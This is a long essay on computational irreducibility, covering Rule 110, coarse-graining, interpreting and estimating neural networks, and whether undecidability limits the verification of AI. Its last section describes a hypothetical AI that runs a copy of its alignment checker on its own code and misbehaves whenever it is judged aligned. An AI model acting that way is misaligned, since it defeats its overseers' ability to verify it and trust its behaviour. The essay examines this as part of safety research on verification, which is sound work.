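### Rule 110 and parallel hardware

Theorists have proved more about Rule 110 than about any other elementary automaton. With black as 1 and white as 0, a 0 changes to 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 changes to 0 if both of its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how to turn any program into a starting row from which Rule 110 carries out that program. The row has one repeating pattern on the left, another on the right and a special pattern between them.

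The original proof that Rule 110 can imitate any computer didn't show that it can do so efficiently. The proof used an intermediate system that stored the contents of the computer's memory in unary, where the number five takes five marks. Thirty binary digits can represent a number above a billion, which takes over a billion marks in unary. If the imitation was that slow, researchers could infer little about how long anyone needs to predict Rule 110 from results about how long computers need to solve a problem.

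*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) removed this slowdown. *Small universal Turing machines* (Neary, 2008) gives an improved version of the proof, which relies on "cyclic tag systems". Each system has a list of words and a string of binary digits. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string, adds the current word to the end if that digit was 1, and moves on to the next word in the list. With the words 001, 01 and 11, the string 011 becomes 11, then 101, then 0111. Neary shows that a cyclic tag system can simulate t steps of an ordinary computation in a number of steps that grows roughly as t² log t. Rule 110 can in turn simulate the tag system efficiently.

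Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A drastically faster way to predict Rule 110 would therefore make every problem in P drastically faster to solve.

This matters for parallel hardware because of another class, NC. It contains the problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, no P-complete problem is in NC, and parallel hardware could never predict Rule 110 exponentially faster than step-by-step simulation does. Wolfram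 "strongly" suspects that Rule 110's outcomes lie outside NC, but concedes that there is no known way to establish it.

Parallel hardware helps up to a point. As Griffeath and Moore explain in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, a serial computer needs about t² updates to find a cell's colour after t steps of a one-dimensional automaton, while a parallel one needs about t rounds because it can update a whole row at once. For a million steps, this reduces a trillion updates to a million rounds. A method that needed only the square root of t rounds, or a thousand for a million steps, would still be consistent with P-completeness.

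*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a later row requires simulating each step in sequence. The theorem is conditional and rules out only very large speedups that work for every starting row. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that more chips can replace a long chain of dependent steps. Although a data centre with a million chips can run a million separate cases at once, it can't in general finish one long case a million times sooner.

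### Speed without a shortcut

A reasoner doesn't need a shortcut to predict something slower than itself. If it runs a million times faster than a process, it can simulate a year of the process in about 32 seconds. It then has the answer almost a year early, even though it went through every step. Bedau's supercalculator has this kind of advantage over people. Zwirn and Delahaye set the advantage aside at the start, since a new computer obviously gets a program's result sooner than an old one. They ask whether another method needs fewer steps.

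A shortcut such as repeated squaring saves steps however fast the target runs, but speed helps only when the target is slower. An AI that is a million times faster than a human brain has no such lead over another AI on similar chips. Suppose both perform the same number of operations per second. If the interpreter needs one operation to reproduce each of the target's, simulating a year of the target's operation takes a year. If it needs ten, the simulation takes ten years.

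A better-designed machine may also need fewer steps, even if its clock is no faster. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, checking whether a word reads the same backwards. With one tape, the machine has to keep moving between the two ends of the word, so the number of steps grows as the square of the word's length. With two tapes, the number grows only in proportion to the length, so a word of a thousand letters takes on the order of a thousand steps instead of a million. However many tapes a machine has, though, a single-tape machine can do the same job in at most about the square of the time, which limits the gain from adding tapes. A reasoner with better hardware could therefore be much faster than people while still being subject to the general limits on computation.

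A simulation running on hardware equal to its target's can still be used to predict the target if it starts earlier. Someone who tests a program before releasing it can run a copy and have the result before the original has done anything. This requires knowing what inputs the original will receive, which is often harder than running the copy.

### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility doesn't make a process unpredictable in the ordinary sense. It rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or are completely precise and certain, and scientists don't demand any of these.

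The restriction to all cases comes from the halting problem, which rules out only a single algorithm that is right every time. The restriction to unlimited time arises because theorists compare methods by how fast the number of steps grows. A method whose steps grow faster may still be quicker over short periods. Suppose a wasteful program for counting bacteria that double each generation performs 100 operations per generation. It needs 900 operations for nine generations, whereas adding the bacteria one by one needs only 511. The program is faster from the tenth generation onwards, but someone who cares only about the first nine can predict its result by adding the bacteria one by one. As for precision, good approximations are often feasible even when an exact answer is hard to find.

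Tabatabaei Ghomi then argues that prediction is a matter of degree. He measures forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are confidently wrong every time. To score one day's rain forecast, one subtracts 1 from the probability given to whichever of rain or no rain happened, squares the result, and adds the square of the other probability. The Brier score is the average over all the days.

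He imagines two forecasters who face ten rainy days and each get six right. The cautious one gives her prediction a 60% probability each day and scores 0.48, where lower is better. The bold one always gives hers 90% and scores 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 that someone who claimed to know nothing would get by saying 50% every day. Neither forecaster simply succeeds or fails, and one could devise similar scores for how precise a prediction is, how far ahead it reaches, or how many kinds of case it covers.

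Even the best scientific predictions are imperfect. Some laws of physics are probabilistic, instruments have limited accuracy, and ordinary computers store numbers to between seven and sixteen decimal digits. Small errors also grow over time. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict something perfectly, the word is useless because it applies to everything in nature.

The argument is partly against Bedau's account of weak emergence. Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts a pendulum, whose position at any time follows from a simple formula, with the ball in a pinball machine. At present, people have to play or simulate the game to learn where the ball will be. Before trigonometry, though, they would have had to follow the pendulum step by step too. Bedau appeals to irreducibility to explain why no future genius will do for pinball what trigonometry did for pendulums. But even if pinball is irreducible,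 that would rule out only perfect predictions over unlimited time, not a genius who predicts well enough to win every game.

The objection shows that an irreducible process need not be unpredictable, but it is less convincing about computers than about pinball. Two runs of a program with the same input and the same recorded random choices can agree in every digit, so exact prediction is an ordinary standard for digital systems, and sometimes it is the standard that matters. Because Rule 110 can carry out any computation, a single cell at a particular time may represent the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a forecast that is right about 99% of the row may be wrong about that cell.

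The objection allows for good approximate predictions but gives no reason to expect them. Whether an irreducible process has useful approximations depends on the process and on what somebody wants to know about it.

### Coarse-graining an irreducible automaton

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such approximations in elementary automata. Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of cells and replaces each block with a single new cell, discarding some of the detail. They then searched for a simple rule that the new cells obey. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that coarse-graining the first row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining its output.

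In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld report coarse-grainings for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including at least one known universal computer. They conclude that complex physical systems can be predictable at some level of description, because in practice people want only coarse-grained information. These coarse-grainings are a stronger reply to Wolfram than the general point about degrees of prediction, because the new rule describes the coarse-grained system exactly for as long as it runs.

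The coarse-grained system may be easy to predict but reveal little about the original. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of Rule 110, which can be coarse-grained into Rule 0. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 at the first step and leaves it there, so predicting it requires no simulation.

A case small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Suppose we divide a row of Rule 110 into blocks of five cells and label each block 1 if it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010. The middle 0 could come only from a cell and its neighbours that read 000, 100 or 111 one step earlier. If they read 000, the new digit to the left of the middle is 0 instead of 1. If they read 100, the new digit to the right of the middle can be 1 only if the new last digit is also 1. If they read 111, the new digit to the left of the middle can be 1 only if the new first digit is also 1. Each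 case contradicts the pattern, so after one update every label is 0 and stays 0, which means the labels follow Rule 0.

The resulting prediction is exact and holds for every starting row and for all time, but it is almost worthless because it rules out only one pattern. Any coarse-graining to Rule 0 has the same weakness, since Rule 0 erases every distinction between blocks after one step.

Rule 146, from the random-looking class, has a more informative coarse-graining. Under this rule, a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is black. The coarse-graining divides the row into blocks of three cells and tracks which blocks are solid, meaning all black. After three steps, a block is solid only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid before. A solid region therefore loses one block from each end every three steps,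 so a region 90 blocks wide will be gone after 135 steps. Anyone can predict this without a simulation, though the prediction leaves out the complicated pattern that replaces the solid region.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's claim that we lose irreducibility when we move to a coarse-grained view is too general. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a system "compactable" if it has a coarse-grained version, and they note that the term leaves open whether that version is reducible. Even a reducible version helps only with questions about the information it keeps. An interpreter that knows which blocks are solid can't work out from that whether a particular cell will be black, unless the cell lies in one of those blocks.

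Coarse-graining gives a mind with better concepts an opportunity that speed alone doesn't. A block of five cells has 32 possible patterns, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, ways to assign each pattern a 0 or 1. Larger blocks allow far more. Most labellings won't give a consistent rule, and people can examine only a few by thinking about them. A superhuman interpreter could search many more and might find one that keeps the information it needs. It would then avoid simulating the original system, just as an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without following every atom.

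### What remains of weak emergence

Weak emergence may be defensible even if large-scale behaviour is often predictable without simulation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* requires an emergent state to have a description shorter than a full listing, so large-scale predictability is part of what makes a pattern emergent. The paper observes that nothing about a purely random state can be predicted at a large scale, whereas someone who attends to gliders and other large shapes in Life can often tell what they will do next.

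The paper also tries to make this independent of human interests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list, but he let the observer's purposes decide how much error to tolerate. The paper follows James Ladyman and Don Ross, who also require a real pattern to carry information that other patterns don't supply and to extend to cases nobody has observed. For example, many curves fit a share's past prices, but an analyst wants one that also fits future prices.

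Whether a record has a short description depends little on the observer. The exact length of the shortest description depends on the computer that reads it, but Zwirn and Delahaye give the standard theorem that these lengths differ between any two universal computers by at most a fixed amount, whatever the record. This difference is negligible for a long record but can determine whether a short one counts as compressible.

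The paper overstates how compressible its example is. It shows a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black, and claims that listing the black cells takes only 29 bits. But identifying each black cell takes eight bits in a simple code, so the list needs 224 bits, more than the 144 bits for the grid itself. A more efficient code that uses only the number of black cells needs about 100 bits. The grid is still compressible, as the paper claims, but by about a third rather than four fifths.

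Tabatabaei Ghomi criticises a similar proposal by Philippe Huneman, who combines unpredictability at a small scale with stable regularities at a larger one. Because nobody can predict any natural phenomenon perfectly, the first requirement excludes nothing. Only the second then distinguishes emergent phenomena from others, and it doesn't involve irreducibility. Measuring emergence by degrees doesn't obviously help either. Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of simulation that a state requires, and found that the amount depends on the formal language and on how one counts steps. Similarly, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents the problem.

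This criticism has less force for automata and computer programs, where exact prediction is possible. We can predict Rule 90's exact behavior with far less work than a simulation takes, but Rule 110 may have no such shortcut. If it has none, that difference between the rules would remain for a more intelligent observer. Bedau can therefore keep his claim that nobody can predict some exact outcomes without a simulation, provided someone proves that processes with such outcomes exist. But it wouldn't follow that every prediction worth making about those processes requires a simulation.

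Even if a system's behavior is compressible, an interpreter that knows only the small-scale rules still has to run the system, or watch it run, to get a record in which to look for patterns. A faster mind might therefore simulate far more than people do at first, then need fewer simulations later if the patterns it finds also hold in cases it hasn't run.

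## What can be predicted about a neural network without running it?

Predicting a neural network can mean predicting any of several processes: the calculation of a single output from a single input, a language model's piece-by-piece writing of a long text, the model's interactions with people and software, or the training that produced its weights. Irreducibility hardly matters for the first, but it could matter for some of the others.

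### One pass, long texts and the outside world

A basic neural network sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. In the simplest designs it takes about one multiplication per weight, so a laptop can run a network with 20,000 weights in a tiny fraction of a second. A large language model needs vastly more computation, but an interpreter with the weights and similar hardware can repeat the pass with about as much computation as the original run.

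Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility doesn't apply to a forward pass, because it concerns an infinite sequence of states and a forward pass stops after the last layer. An interpreter that has run the pass knows every number in it, so if it still can't say why the network labelled a healthy lung as cancerous, the reason isn't that it calculates too slowly.

Running a network on one input reveals little about its output on others. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take about 10²³⁶ forms. Nobody can run a network on all of them, so any general claim about the network has to cover untested inputs.

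A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. The number of consecutive steps therefore grows with the length of the text, as it does in an automaton. A model could write out successive rows of Rule 110. If it made no mistakes, a general method for predicting long outputs exponentially faster than the model writes them would also predict Rule 110 exponentially faster, which is impossible if P and NC differ. But most text isn't like this. For example, we can predict that a model asked for a recipe will list some ingredients without simulating thousands of passes.

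An interpreter can also run a copy of the model, but this isn't enough to predict what the model will do when it acts in the world. An AI agent that negotiates with a supplier, for example, receives replies that its weights don't determine, so the interpreter has to predict the supplier too.

### Is training irreducible?

Training is a long series of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. At each step, the learning algorithm measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly accordingly.

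Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish opacity about what a trained network does from "learning opacity", a lack of understanding of how its weights develop during training. They point out that researchers have full access to the training process, including the data, the code and an exact description of every update, but still struggle to explain much of what happens. They conclude that learning opacity comes from the complexity of the process, not from limited access or limited minds.

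They identify three sources of this complexity. Training is sensitive to how researchers choose the initial weights. In one study they cite, the same network learned a task with one method and failed to learn it with another. Training also involves feedback, because each weight's update depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Finally, training depends on the data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an invisible change to a single training image flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

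Because networks can't learn without these properties, Stein and Raidl infer that some of the opacity "may be irreducible". They mean that nobody could remove it without changing how networks learn, which is different from saying that training has no computational shortcut. Their inference also assumes that a process stays opaque as long as it has these properties, but simple examples count against that assumption.

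One example is the logistic map, which they use to illustrate sensitivity. It is a rule for population growth in which each new value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the old one. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Yet this version of the map has an exact formula. If we write the starting value as sin²θ, each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Anyone with a calculator can use this to get from 0.52 to 0.996 without computing the nine values in between. Sensitivity means the predictor needs a very accurate starting value, but people who train a network can record the exact one.

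Training that involves feedback can also have a formula that gives its result without running every step. Suppose a network has a single weight, the best value for it is 3, and each update moves it a fifth of the remaining distance. This is feedback, because each update depends on the current weight, which depends on earlier updates. But if the weight starts at 0, its distance from 3 after n steps is 3 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.035 after 20 steps. Realistic networks have no known formula of this kind, so their training may well be irreducible, but sensitivity and feedback don't establish that it is.

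Stein and Raidl's claim that limited minds don't cause opacity is also hard to reconcile with how they measure understanding. They ask whether a researcher can predict roughly how training will go without exact calculation, and whether she can steer it, but both depend on the researcher's abilities. The altered image in Koh and Liang's experiment looks unchanged to a person, but a program that compares pixels would detect the difference immediately. Koh and Liang chose the alteration by calculating how changes to a training image would affect the network's predictions, so the effect was partly predictable.

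The remaining limit is resources. Finding out exactly how a large model would have turned out with different data may require training it again, at enormous cost. Interpreting the finished model is easier because the interpreter can start from the final weights, however they arose.

A network's weights can sometimes be used to infer part of its training history. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) stopped training small image networks after three updates and gave the stored numbers to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text. Some were running averages that start at 1 by default and keep nine tenths of their old value at each update. Many of these were close to 0.9³ = 0.729, and Claude correctly inferred that training had lasted about three steps.

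### From emergent order to inscrutable networks

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls neural networks "emergent orders", a term he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. An emergent order results from human action but not human design, through a gradual search for whatever works. Ball says such orders are computationally irreducible. He therefore expects neural networks to remain partly illegible to human reason, and he warns regulators not to demand perfect explanations.

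The step from emergent order to irreducibility is the weakest part of the argument, because how a thing came about doesn't determine whether it has a short description. Ball's own examples of emergent order include crystals. No one designs a crystal, but it consists of one small arrangement of atoms repeated over and over, so a chemist who knows that arrangement can work out where an atom a million layers away will be.

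Irreducibility alone wouldn't stop an interpreter either, since the interpreter can easily repeat a forward pass. Ball is concerned instead that the completed calculation may have no summary that people can follow.

He supports this in two ways. First, he cites Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who compared very rare features in networks to dark matter. A feature is a pattern or concept that a network has learned to detect. Olah wrote that, without major breakthroughs, features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to find. Rare features are hard to find when researchers study a network by feeding it examples, because a feature that appears once in a billion inputs takes about a billion examples to see once. A method that found features directly in the weights might not have this problem.

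Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that machine learning works partly because nobody requires the result to be understandable. He thinks engineers who insisted on understanding every step would lose access to irreducible processes that do the job. He draws a parallel with biological evolution, which he also connects to irreducibility. If he is right, the most capable networks may be harder to understand than weaker ones. But the passage that Ball quotes rules out only the expectation of a "global human-level explanation". It leaves open whether a mind with more memory and more concepts could find an explanation at its own level.

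Ball also concedes that engineers may make neural networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". He denies only that they can ever be perfectly predictable. For most safety purposes, a very predictable network would be a great improvement on today's networks.

### Shortcuts that networks learn

A network that computes the result of a many-step process may have learned to do it in fewer steps. Researchers can test this by training networks to predict processes whose rules the researchers already know.

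In 2024, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on 32 million histories of a cellular automaton. The network saw the first half of each history and had to continue it. It got simple behaviour basically right, but with complex behaviour it was often only roughly right. It got the details wrong, and small errors made everything after them worse. More training helped, but by the end Wolfram doubted that training it further would help much.

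This result fits irreducibility but is weak evidence for it. Each layer of such a network computes its values from nearby cells, much as an automaton does, so a network with 59 layers could in principle carry out many of the steps one by one. Its failure may therefore show only that training didn't find a solution the network could have implemented. The network was also tiny by current standards.

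Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, obtained much better results with simpler processes called finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. A light switch, for example, has two states, "on" and "off", and reads instructions that are each either "toggle" or "do nothing". The obvious way to find its final state is to follow the instructions in order, which takes 1,024 steps for 1,024 instructions.

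A faster method combines the instructions. Two toggles in a row have the same effect as doing nothing, and a toggle followed by "do nothing" has the same effect as a toggle. The method can therefore replace every pair of neighbouring instructions with a single one, all at the same time. The first round leaves 512 instructions, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can simulate any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

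The method depends on the automaton having few states. Each combined instruction is a table that lists the next state for every current state. The table for a light switch has two entries, but a row of 64 cells under Rule 110 has 2⁶⁴ possible states, so its table would need more than 18 billion billion entries. The proof also requires layers whose width grows with the number of states, up to the square of that number. The theorem therefore gives no useful shortcut for long rows of Rule 110, and it doesn't conflict with the evidence that none exists.

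Some automata allow even shallower solutions. A single layer can handle the light switch by counting the toggles and checking whether the total is odd. For a large family of automata, the number of layers needn't grow with the input's length. The others include an automaton that tracks how five objects have been shuffled. Liu and colleagues show that these need more layers for longer inputs, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.

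A proof that a shortcut exists doesn't show that training will find it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Even with only two possible symbols, there are about 10³⁰ such sequences, and the networks were trained on at most a million, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was right more than 99% of the time. With so few layers, the networks can't have processed the 100 symbols one at a time. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

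*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the work to automata that calculate with numbers as they read. In its experiments on sequences of 64 symbols, training produced a good enough solution for more than half of the automata. In theory, about six layers should be enough, since 2⁶ is 64, but the number needed in practice didn't always match.

The learned shortcuts were also brittle. A network that solves the light switch problem by counting toggles must learn which totals are odd, and it may not learn this for totals that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues predicted from their construction that networks would fail on such totals. The trained networks did, and they also failed on sequences longer than those in training. When the researchers trained a transformer to write down each state before calculating the next, and to attend mainly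 to recent symbols, it learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate in both tests.

Here, people predicted a network's mistakes by understanding its method, but they had to think of that method first. An interpreter that looked inside the network for a record of whether the light was on after each instruction might not find one, because the network was keeping a count instead.

### Reading the weights

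By late 2026, some language models could predict the behaviour of certain networks exactly without running them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plays a small version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The network had not been trained. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written its 20,486 weights directly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra the weights and the rules of the game, and asked each to write a program in ordinary code equivalent to the network. The models could analyse the weights with software but could not run the network, any of its layers or the game.

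Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. The two models' explanations of how the network works also matched. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks that the ball is supposed to break. The models also translated three weaker networks correctly, including their mistakes.

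The Breakout network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many of its units work like on-off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes networks that language models write as programs in network form. In 21 written networks from an earlier project, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. If a model can translate such a network back into a program, that doesn't show it can do the same for a trained network.

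The results for trained networks are much weaker. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. Most of what it found was visible in the first layer, and a simple heat map would have shown it to a person too.

Ahmed's tests on image networks with about 125,000 parameters had a similar outcome. One network sorted satellite photos into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly noticed that the network linked green to one of its outputs, which meant "trees", but it concluded that the photos showed animals and that the output meant "frog". In another test, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network that recognises vehicles and animals. Claude found the group of outputs for vehicles, but named them after the animals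 in those positions in a well-known dataset.

These tests show little about what an AI with better tools could do, because Claude had no calculator, most tests were run only once, and following so many weights by hand in a single reply may be too much for any reader. But irreducibility can't explain why the Breakout network was so much easier to read, since each interpreter had all the weights and each target needed only a few layers of calculation. The obvious difference is that someone had designed the Breakout network around a few simple rules.

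### Estimating what nobody has computed

An interpreter that can't derive a network's behaviour may still be able to estimate it. The network's weights and input already determine its output, so the interpreter is uncertain only because it hasn't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't fit this kind of uncertainty well, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

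No one has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π. The digit is either a 7 or it isn't, but the sensible probability for a 7 is 10%, because about a tenth of the known digits are sevens and no one knows a quick way to pick them out. If someone proved that this digit was odd, the sensible probability would rise to 20%. Such beliefs are calibrated if, among many claims given a probability of 10%, about a tenth are true.

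In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for beliefs of this kind, called the logical induction criterion. It uses an imaginary market with a ticket for every mathematical claim, which pays one dollar if somebody eventually proves the claim. Each day the reasoner sets the price of every ticket to the probability it assigns to the claim, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

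Suppose the reasoner keeps setting a price of 30 cents on tickets that pay $1 if a particular digit of π is 7, for later and later digits. A trader can sell it these tickets forever and pay out on only about one in ten, so her profits grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to move the price towards 10 cents. It ends up with well-calibrated beliefs about digits it hasn't computed, without ever finding a shortcut to any of them.

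The criterion guarantees good beliefs only in the long run. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first trillion days and still meet it, because traders can make only limited profits in that time. We can't determine from the criterion when the prices become trustworthy. Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that meets it, but this algorithm is far too slow to use. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to an engineer who has to decide next week whether to release a model.

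In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general method of estimating a quantity from the structure of whatever produces it. The method would start by assuming that the parts are unrelated, which they called the presumption of independence, and would revise its estimate whenever someone pointed out a connection.

Suppose a network gives a dangerous output only when three of its features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the network gives that output on one input in a million. If we then see from the weights that two of the features respond to the same thing and are always active together, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. We can make both estimates without running the network on dangerous inputs, though both could be wrong if we missed another connection.

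### Rare outputs without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into algorithms for a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The algorithms estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random weights, given inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

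The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. Some averages can instead be calculated from exact formulas, without running the network. For example, if a ReLU unit's inputs follow a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to a bell curve. We can therefore track the average, the spread and the relations between units from layer to layer. Further terms, called higher-order cumulants, correct for differences between the true distribution and a bell curve.

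Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling, and that the saving grows in proportion to the width of the network. In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, the error for a given amount of computation was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and between 10 and 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

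The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm about as much computing as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Running that many samples reveals little about an event rarer than one in 5,695, and guessing that it never happens gives a smaller error than sampling does. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It did better than every alternative they tried until the events were as rare as about one in 57 million.

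A company that tests a model on a million examples will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, but the public may encounter it within days. An estimate based on the weights could reveal the risk in advance. Wu and colleagues hope eventually to train networks against such estimates, so that they learn to avoid disasters that never occurred in training.

So far the guarantees cover only wide networks with random weights, not trained ones. Earlier work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained language models. Methods that extrapolated from a model's internal values did better than plain sampling. Searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still, but it involves running the model.

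Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about how training selected the weights. They repeat a conjecture, which they acknowledge is bold, that with this information, reasoning about a network's mechanism can match any method of estimation, including sampling. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play a single game. The opacity of training would also become a practical problem for interpreters, who could no longer rely on the finished weights alone.

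### Does every rare behaviour have an explanation?

All of these methods need some structure to work with. The Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether such structure always exists when a system does something extremely unlikely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) explains the conjecture with random reversible circuits, which turn each string of binary digits into a string of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs.

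A random circuit that takes strings of 30 binary digits as input will almost certainly turn at least one input ending in ten zeros into an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing such an output, so we would expect roughly 1,000 cases. The chance of there being none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. If we found a circuit with none, we would suspect that something in its design prevented them.

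The conjecture makes this suspicion precise by claiming that there is a reasonably fast program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and accepts or rejects the explanation. The verifier accepts some explanation for every circuit with the rare property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. It may therefore accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits, far more than actually have the property. An explanation is thus much weaker than a proof, because it only has to show that the circuit is unusual in a relevant way.

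According to Dunbar and Aaronson, proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which makes interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models too. Neither outcome would settle whether real networks are interpretable, because training doesn't pick circuits at random.

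As a first step towards neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson ask when a random network behaves like a random function, so that its output on one input tells us almost nothing about its output on another. They find that, in very wide and deep networks, this depends on whether the function each unit applies is non-linear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU averages 0.399, so it fails unless that amount is subtracted from it. For such networks, they suggest a rare property similar to the one for circuits, namely that no input in a given set makes all of the outputs negative. The analysis uses an approximation, and for most functions the width has to grow exponentially with the number of layers, so these networks are far from the ones people use.

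The conjecture is that an acceptable explanation exists and that a verifier can check it quickly. Even a proof wouldn't guarantee that an interpreter could find that explanation quickly.

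## Does undecidability stop an AI from verifying another AI?

Knowing that a network gives a dangerous output about once in a billion uses may be enough to decide whether to release it, but guaranteeing that it never gives one requires a verifier. People who doubt that any verifier, however intelligent, could guarantee this usually cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to AI verifiers as much as to human ones. But writers have also used it to draw conclusions about superintelligence, self-modifying AI and physics, and many of those conclusions require further assumptions.

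### Rice's theorem

A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. "Never prints the word *fire*" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, and anyone can check the latter by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, which means no single algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

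Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove a version of this for harm. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker that takes any program and input and always correctly reports whether running them will harm people. Now take an arbitrary program T and an input I, and write this new program:

```
run T on input I
do harm
```

T runs in isolation, so it can't do harm itself. The new program's second line does harm, and the program reaches that line exactly when T stops. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since anyone can write such a program for any T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so there is no perfect checker.

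The same method works for other semantic properties. A program that runs forever without doing anything either has the property or lacks it. Because the property is non-trivial, some program Q differs from this silent program in that respect. If we replace "do harm" with "behave like Q", the combined program behaves like Q if T stops and like the silent program if it doesn't. Checking whether the combined program has the property would therefore reveal whether T stops.

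*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. An AI model could contain a copy of the checker, run it on the model's own code, then misbehave if the checker calls the model aligned and behave well if it calls the model misaligned. Either verdict would be wrong, so the checker can avoid an error only by not giving one.

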